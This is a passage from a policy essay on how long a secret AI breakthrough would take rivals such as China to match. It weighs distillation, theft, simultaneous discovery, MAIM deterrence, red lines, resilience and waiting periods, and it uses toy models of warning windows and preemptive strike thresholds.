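All these figures use release dates, but a developer can use a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller version of Mythos, reached the public only in June, 15 weeks after staff gained access to Mythos. If the models that China has matched so far also had delays of about 15 weeks, a five-month gap between releases would be more than eight months in practice. Chinese developers also hold models back, which would offset some of the added delay, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing.

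In past cases, rivals also had help from the leader. A developer can ask a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. Distillation doesn't require much text. Researchers passed much of DeepSeek-R1's skill to smaller models using about four billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

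Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, made the same accusation against Moonshot. Nobody outside the three companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. Distilled models tend to do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, so distillation could make the gap look smaller on benchmarks than it really is.

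In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from America, and the use of American models in Chinese research. They ask whether China would overtake American companies that deliberately slowed down, but their division applies equally to a leader that speeds up in secret.

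If a breakthrough were kept secret, a rival would lose much of the progress it derives from the leader's models. It cannot distil a model without seeing its answers, and its engineers cannot use a model that the developer keeps to itself. The average of six and a half months therefore describes how quickly a rival catches up with products it can buy. Catching up with a hidden model would probably take longer, unless the rival stole it.

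### How a breakthrough spreads

The quickest legal way for a rival to learn a new method is to read published research. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepSeek published R1's methods along with its weights. But the leading American companies now keep most of their methods to themselves. The leader can also learn from papers its followers publish, and Epoch AI notes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

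People carry methods with them when they change jobs, and this too happens in both directions. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. A leader that can afford the best people probably gains more from this movement than it loses, but one returning researcher may be enough to reveal a particular secret.

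Theft can be faster than either. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very probably steal an American model. A thief would not need to understand how the developer made the model, but would still need chips to run it. If AI does the research, a rival with a tenth as many chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, and its research would fall behind again.

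A rival can also benefit from learning that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister after he first ran a mile in under four minutes. Laboratories that know a breakthrough exists stop wondering whether the effort is worthwhile. For example, a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

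These examples all began with an announcement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted people to know what they had achieved, but a developer seeking a decisive advantage would not. A rival would then lack both the method and the encouragement of knowing that it worked.

Even a rival that learned the whole method at once would have to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for such a training run, during which a leader moving at the usual pace would gain another 3.5 ECI points. The rival would also need to run experiments to get the method working. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for extensive experiments.

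Compute limits what a rival can do with a new method after adopting it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If both sides adopt the same improvement, the gap in compute remains, and it matters more for methods that work better at larger scale. Epoch AI doubts that copying, distillation and clever research together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it does not rule this out if there is another breakthrough like reasoning models.

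Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most at the frontier, and they expect developers without growing access to it to fall behind there. They also think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its competitors, which limits how much a secret method can help its inventor. A breakthrough is therefore most dangerous when the developer using it already has the most chips.

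China's shortage may not last. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a model that the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips and released in June 2026. He also points out that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, which means more companies could adopt a new method once it reaches the country.

### Two laboratories with the same discovery

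If competitors tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, a secret breakthrough will not stay exclusive for long. One example came from theoretical computer science in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The hypothesis held that for every method, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with *n*, though perhaps with a smaller base than 2.

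On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that its AI had found. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. The two companies separately disproved a hypothesis that had stood for more than two decades, within days or weeks of each other.

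The most likely explanation is that both had recently built models strong enough to solve the problem. If so, discoveries may come in clusters whenever the leading models reach a new level. A company that found a better training method with its newest model could then expect a competitor with an equally good model to find it soon after.

That reasoning applies to rivals with similar resources, and a rival in China may not have them. To find the same result, it would need a model about as capable as the leader's and enough chips to run the search. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so their simultaneous discovery shows only that neither would have kept the result from the other for long. Two American companies that found the same training method could not easily dominate each other, but both could still pull ahead of China.

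A training method is also harder to find and confirm than a refutation. Everyone in the field knew the hypothesis and what would disprove it, but nobody has a comparable description of the training method to look for. Confirming such a method takes a large training run, so a rival short of chips might have the right idea and never be able to test it.

Public cases of simultaneous discovery give a biased picture too. Both companies gained prestige by publishing the refutation, so outsiders could see that both had found it. A company that finds a valuable training method has good reason to keep it secret. If it does, and no other company finds the method, the discovery never appears in the public record.

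### When a lead becomes irreversible

The warning window closes when the leader's advantage can no longer be undone, and writers on MAIM disagree about when that would happen. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could happen soon after an intelligence recursion begins, when a lead of a few months could quickly grow too large to overcome. They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI can help make smarter AI.

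In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, superintelligence would then produce weapons. A state that alone had superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new kinds of drones, highly destructive cyberattacks and defences against ballistic missiles. They consider the ability to keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than everyone else more important than any one of these. Nuclear deterrence might then fail altogether, since it depends on an attacked country being able to strike back.

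Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader in AI would dominate its rivals. There may be no sudden jump, in which case nobody would get far enough ahead, and a follower could stay close through theft. They also expect that nuclear states could harden their weapons against cyberattacks and an AI-directed first strike. A leader would be powerful but still constrained by a country that could destroy its cities. They think it is very uncertain how quickly superintelligence would become a decisive military advantage.

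Physical production is another reason to expect delay. A superintelligence might design a missile defence in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build, test and install thousands of interceptors. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not turn this monopoly into lasting control over the Soviet Union, partly because it built few bombs at first and partly because its leaders chose not to start another war.

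Production would delay some weapons much more than others. A cyberweapon is software, so a state could use it as soon as it worked. If AI could find and disable nuclear command systems through a rival's computer networks, production delays would give the rival little protection. AI might also speed up manufacturing, but mines, factories and power stations take time to build even with excellent plans. These delays make it unlikely that a lead in AI would become a decisive military advantage within weeks, unless nuclear forces turn out to be badly exposed to cyberattack.

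The point of no return also depends on how the rival plans to respond. If it plans to build a competing system, it has until the leader is improving too fast to catch. If it plans to rely on its nuclear weapons, it has until the leader can neutralise them, perhaps years later. If it plans sabotage, it has until the leader has protected its project. Hendrycks and Khoja think that is a long way off, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury and a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney answer that the owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it or train its models elsewhere, so an attack may only delay the leader.

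### A worked example of the warning window

The following toy case puts numbers on the inequality. Nobody knows how many ECI points separate the first recognisable sign from an irreversible lead, so the distance is invented. Suppose it is 14 points, which takes the frontier 12 months at its recent pace. Suppose also that the rival needs seven months to respond, slightly more than the average catch-up time. The window is then:

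**window in months = 12 × (distance in points − size of any jump) ÷ points gained per year**

The last column of the table uses the ten catch-up times measured earlier and counts how many would have fitted inside the window.

| Case | Distance left after any jump | Points gained per year | Window | Result for a seven-month response | Past catch-ups that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 14 | 14 | 12 months | 5 months to spare | 10 of 10 |
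| A 5-point jump | 9 | 14 | 7.7 months | Under 1 month to spare | 8 of 10 |
| Twice the pace | 14 | 28 | 6 months | 1 month too late | 5 of 10 |
| Both | 9 | 28 | 3.9 months | 3 months too late | 1 of 10 |

The 5-point jump is about the size of the one that came with reasoning models. It uses up nearly all of the rival's margin, but the rival still responds in time. Doubling the pace of progress reduces the margin more than the jump does, even though progress stays smooth and no single model looks surprising. A steady acceleration can therefore leave a rival without enough warning, just as a jump can.

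With these figures, the rival can't respond in time if the jump is bigger than 5.8 points or if the pace rises above 24 points a year, 1.7 times the present rate. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress recently sped up about twofold, which is above that limit, but its estimate for all developers is 1.4, which is below it. At 1.4 times the present pace, the rival has 8.6 months, which is long enough to respond, but adding a 5-point jump cuts the window to 5.5 months, which is too short.

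The later an acceleration starts, the less it shortens the rival's window to respond. If the pace doubles two months after the first sign, the window is seven months. A 5-point jump at any time in the first 7.7 months leaves a window of 7.7 months, because it removes the same distance whenever it comes. A later jump closes the window at once.

The example is too favorable to the rival in one way, because it treats matching the leader's old level as a complete response. During the seven months the rival takes to reach that level, a leader improving by 14 points a year gains another eight points, and one improving by 28 gains another 16. If the danger lies in the size of the lead, matching the old level doesn't remove it. Sabotage and negotiation avoid this problem because both aim to slow the leader down.

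In another way the example is too harsh, because the rival may speed up too. Suppose its seven months consist of four months of technical work and three months for officials to confirm the warning and decide what to do. If AI doubles the speed of the technical work, the response takes five months and fits inside the six-month window, though it would still be too slow if there were also a jump. But the rival would probably gain less from AI than the leader. Epoch AI points out that the companies with the most compute can use more copies of the best models for their own research. Faster research also would not shorten the three months that officials need.

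## What the possibility of surprise does to a rival's decisions

The possibility of a breakthrough can change a rival's behaviour even if the breakthrough never happens. Leaders who think a competitor could leap ahead without warning may act against it while they still can, even with no evidence that it has done so. How tempting this is depends on how they weigh the risk of acting needlessly against the risk of waiting too long.

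### Missing a threat or reacting to a false one

A government that suspects its rival of nearing a decisive advantage can err by waiting when the threat is real or by acting when it isn't. In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives an example of each. American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new design, allowing China to reach superintelligence first. Or American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service.

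Call the probability that the threat is real *p*, the loss from missing a real threat *L*, and the cost of acting on a false alarm *C*. Waiting does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *pL*. In this simple version, acting does harm only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is the cheaper choice once *p* rises above a threshold:

**p∗ = C ÷ (C + L)**

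If missing a real threat is as bad as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real. If missing a real threat is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. A government that acted every time its suspicion just reached that level would be wrong 20 times out of 21.

Officials' suspicion can pass such a low threshold without any evidence, and may stay above it even after they look and find nothing. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the leader has made a secret breakthrough. They think a laboratory with a breakthrough would look ordinary from outside 80 per cent of the time, and one without a breakthrough 95 per cent of the time. If they look and find nothing unusual, their suspicion falls only to 8.6 per cent. If they could detect nine out of ten breakthroughs, finding nothing would lower it to 1.2 per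 cent.

### Retaliation, failure and the option to wait

Acting against a real threat may provoke retaliation, and it may also fail. Let *K* be the total loss from acting, including any from retaliation, and *s* the chance that acting removes the threat. Acting is then worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that the threat is real, is greater than *K* ÷ (*sL*). The following thresholds assume that *L*, the loss from missing a real threat, is 20 units.

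| Full cost of acting | Certain to work | Works half the time | Works a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

Several critics of the MAIM deterrence proposal think the true position is towards the bottom right of this table. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects interference to delay a project rather than end it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he reports that players in tabletop exercises often interfered covertly with each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen it stop either,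 though he admits the sample is small.

The loss from a missed threat is just as uncertain. If James Fearon is right that even a much stronger AI power could not safely invade or coerce a nuclear state, *L* may be only four times the cost of a false alarm, which puts the basic threshold at 20 per cent instead of 5. But leaders act on the loss they expect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but concedes that the US government has less influence over leaders' beliefs than companies that benefit from dramatic claims when seeking investment.

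The basic formula also assumes that a government must act now or never, although it can usually wait and look again. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real, missing a real threat does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and two more months of spying would settle the matter. If a false alarm does harm *C*, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.9*C*. Waiting does harm only if the threat is real and a jump during those two months makes it too late to act. If the chance of such a jump is *q*, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × *q* × 20*C*, or 2*qC*. Waiting is therefore better unless *q* is above 45 per cent, even though 10 per cent is twice the basic threshold for acting.

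If the government's suspicion is 50 per cent, the same calculation favours acting once *q* exceeds 5 per cent. A possible jump should therefore have little effect on a government with a faint suspicion but a large effect on one whose suspicion is near 50 per cent. This holds only if two months of spying would provide an answer. If the breakthrough would be just as well hidden afterwards, the government gains nothing by waiting.

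### The pressure to strike first

Arnold thinks the fear of a fast breakthrough could start a spiral. A frightened state may decide that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination by its rival. The leader can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first. Each side knows the other is reasoning the same way, which adds to the pressure on both.

Suppose, in the same example, that each government puts the chance that the other has made a breakthrough at only 3 per cent. The expected loss is 0.6*C* from waiting and 0.97*C* from acting, so both wait. Now suppose each also sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack first out of fear, inflicting a loss of 5*C*, and believes that striking first would prevent this. The expected loss from waiting rises to 1.1*C*, so both should attack, although neither has learned anything new about the other's AI.

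China might not reason this way. Mueller points out that it might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Attacking those companies would destroy what it hoped to copy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. He wrote that before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, so Chinese views may have changed. Mueller also notes that states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war. However, he argues that desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling something similar if they were about to lose the race decisively.

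Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the same collection that the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would soon know where they stood. Miles Brundage answers in his chapter that racing makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, because a fast race in secret would leave rivals just as uncertain and give them less time.

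Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and possible sudden breakthroughs could drive states to escalate early or by mistake. They attribute this pressure to the race to superintelligence and argue that it would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM makes the situation safer because states would explain what worries them, begin with limited interference and escalate only if the other side ignored them.

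They are probably right about the source of the pressure, but a doctrine can still change how readily states give in to it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects. That would reduce the political damage from acting, including from acting by mistake. If *C* halves and *L* stays at 20 times the old value of *C*, the threshold falls from 4.8 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Starting with limited interference also lowers the threshold, because each false alarm does less damage, but there will be more false alarms, and any of them could escalate.

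### Where to draw a red line

A red line is an activity that a state says will provoke a response. MAIM's main example is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors. Abecassis thinks this red line comes too late, because a rival that reacts only once recursion is under way has almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months to years, but that helps only if the rival can tell when it began.

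Abecassis doubts that a rival could respond in time. AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. Anthropic's experience supports him. The company and METR spent months unsure whether AI had doubled the company's rate of progress, and a foreign government would have had far less evidence. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at general programming will usually be better at AI research too.

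He also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Its proponents say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs to know when a rival has crossed the line before it can threaten a response, and it may not find out without the inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful, and they want states to clarify their lines through continuing talks.

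The power grid comparison is weaker for a secret breakthrough. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so only the response is uncertain. With a hidden algorithm, the victim may not know anything has happened, and the developer may not know which of its activities looks threatening from outside. Vagueness then encourages caution but also makes false alarms more likely.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This would mean preventing the most advanced AI development altogether instead of policing its last stage, and he acknowledges that the world would wait longer for some of the benefits.

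A secret algorithm would weaken even a limit on training compute. Suppose two states limit training runs to a tenth of the compute they believe to be dangerous. If ordinary algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8 each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it uses up the tenfold margin in about 2.2 years, so the states would have to keep lowering the limit. A sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency would let a developer go well past the danger point without breaking the limit. The limit could still help against breakthroughs that work only at large scale, by preventing the large experiments developers need to discover them.

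In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM soon after it was published. They were sceptical of any red line that depends on judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. As Mazarr recounts, they found it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. They expected each side to watch the other with growing suspicion, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

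They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. If a state links its threats to especially dangerous methods such as intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones, and it may have to divert money from research to protection. This answers the objection only if the safer methods are nearly as good. A developer with a secret method that promises a decisive lead would lose much more by switching to a safer one.

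### Surviving a rival's lead

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the damage a surprise can do than try to prevent one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy, inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

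Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, under which neither superpower could gain much from striking first. He instead proposes resilience, good intelligence, enough investment to keep up, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

In the two-mistake calculation, resilience reduces *L*, the loss from a missed threat. If preparation cuts *L* from 20 times the loss from a false alarm to four times, the threshold for acting rises from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent, and a government can wait longer for better evidence. Resilience also helps against breakthroughs that nobody detects. But a country has to pay for most of this protection in advance, and it may choose the wrong kind, because a secret advance could produce a weapon its planners had not considered.

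Mazarr is confident partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. A large breakthrough would overturn that assumption. He says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments that are less gradual than he expects, and the case for resilience does not depend on his forecast. Promises not to attack are more vulnerable to a breakthrough, because a government that suddenly believed it was about to lose everything would have little reason to keep them.

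### A waiting period for new models

Another way to give everyone more time is to slow the leader's progress after each advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation for frontier developers that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the time for safety work and opposes a general pause, but the wait would also give a rival government more time.

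Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and the company calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

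Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could greatly reduce the risks.

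A four-month delay could still matter to a rival. In the earlier toy case, a rival needed seven months to respond but had only six when the leader's pace doubled, and 3.9 when there was also a jump. Four more months would give it enough time in both cases, though with less than a month to spare if there was a jump. This is only an illustration, since the delay comes from a different model with its own assumptions.

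The wait would have a larger effect after a breakthrough than after an ordinary advance, because researchers who have to keep using the old model lose much more when the new one is far better. For the same reason, the developer would be more tempted to break the rule or to argue that it did not apply. The wait also restricts only research, so if a breakthrough produced a model that could find weaknesses in a rival's military networks, the rule would not prevent its owner from using it for that.

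Someone would have to check that developers were waiting. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. A hash does not reveal how the model works, so sending one would not give away the company's methods. The scheme would not cover a model that the developer never registered.

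The leader also has to worry about falling behind. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait that China did not match would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

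### Which remedies work against a secret advance

The remedies differ in which part of the inequality between warning window and response time they change.

| Remedy | What it changes | Use against a secret algorithmic advance |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on chips and data centres | The window opens earlier, and detection is quicker | Works until the gain exceeds the safety margin |
| Inspection of data centres | Detection and decision are quicker | Little, unless it reveals how efficiently the chips are used |
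| Inspection of research | Detection and decision are quicker | Strong, if the developer admits inspectors and the rival trusts them |
| Resilience | The window closes later, and a missed threat costs less | Works without detection, but may not cover an unexpected weapon |
| Keeping pace | Catching up takes less time | Helps once the rival learns the method |
| A wait before new models assist research | The leader's advantage grows more slowly | Helps if the developer declares the model and obeys the rule |

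Inspecting research comes closest to solving the problem, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Arnold objects that AI tools for verification do not yet exist and might arrive too late. Even if the tools worked, an inspector who could confirm that a data centre was running a training job might not know that the job used a method ten times as efficient. The inspector would have to see the code or experimental results to find that out.

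The leader has a reason to refuse inspection, because an inspector who understands a secret algorithm can pass it on. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as being in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and inspections strict enough to tell them apart would expose industrial and military secrets. As a possible compromise, independent evaluators inside a company could tell outsiders that something important had changed without explaining how, much as METR did at Anthropic. But a foreign government would have to believe them without seeing the evidence and trust that they had access to every important project.

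Better communication is easier to arrange and can shorten the time a government needs to decide. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help officials quickly clear up a false alarm, such as one caused by a sudden purchase of chips for an ordinary commercial service. It would do little to uncover an advance that one side wanted to hide.

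A rival that keeps pace can more easily adopt a new method or find it independently. But its efforts to keep up can look like an attempt to get ahead, which gives the other country a reason to speed up too. A faster race leaves both countries less time to respond to later developments.

A rival can build resilience without discovering the leader's secret, but what a country chooses to protect matters. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid shielding AI projects from sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that rivals can still disable frightens them less. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that nobody can gain by attacking them. Mueller observes that a country cannot fully pursue both policies, since the protection that deters a rival also removes the vulnerability that reassures it. A leader that begins to shield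 its projects may also give a frightened rival a reason to attack before the shielding is finished. Protecting nuclear forces, power grids and hospitals carries less of this risk, because it makes a country harder to defeat without making its AI projects harder to stop.
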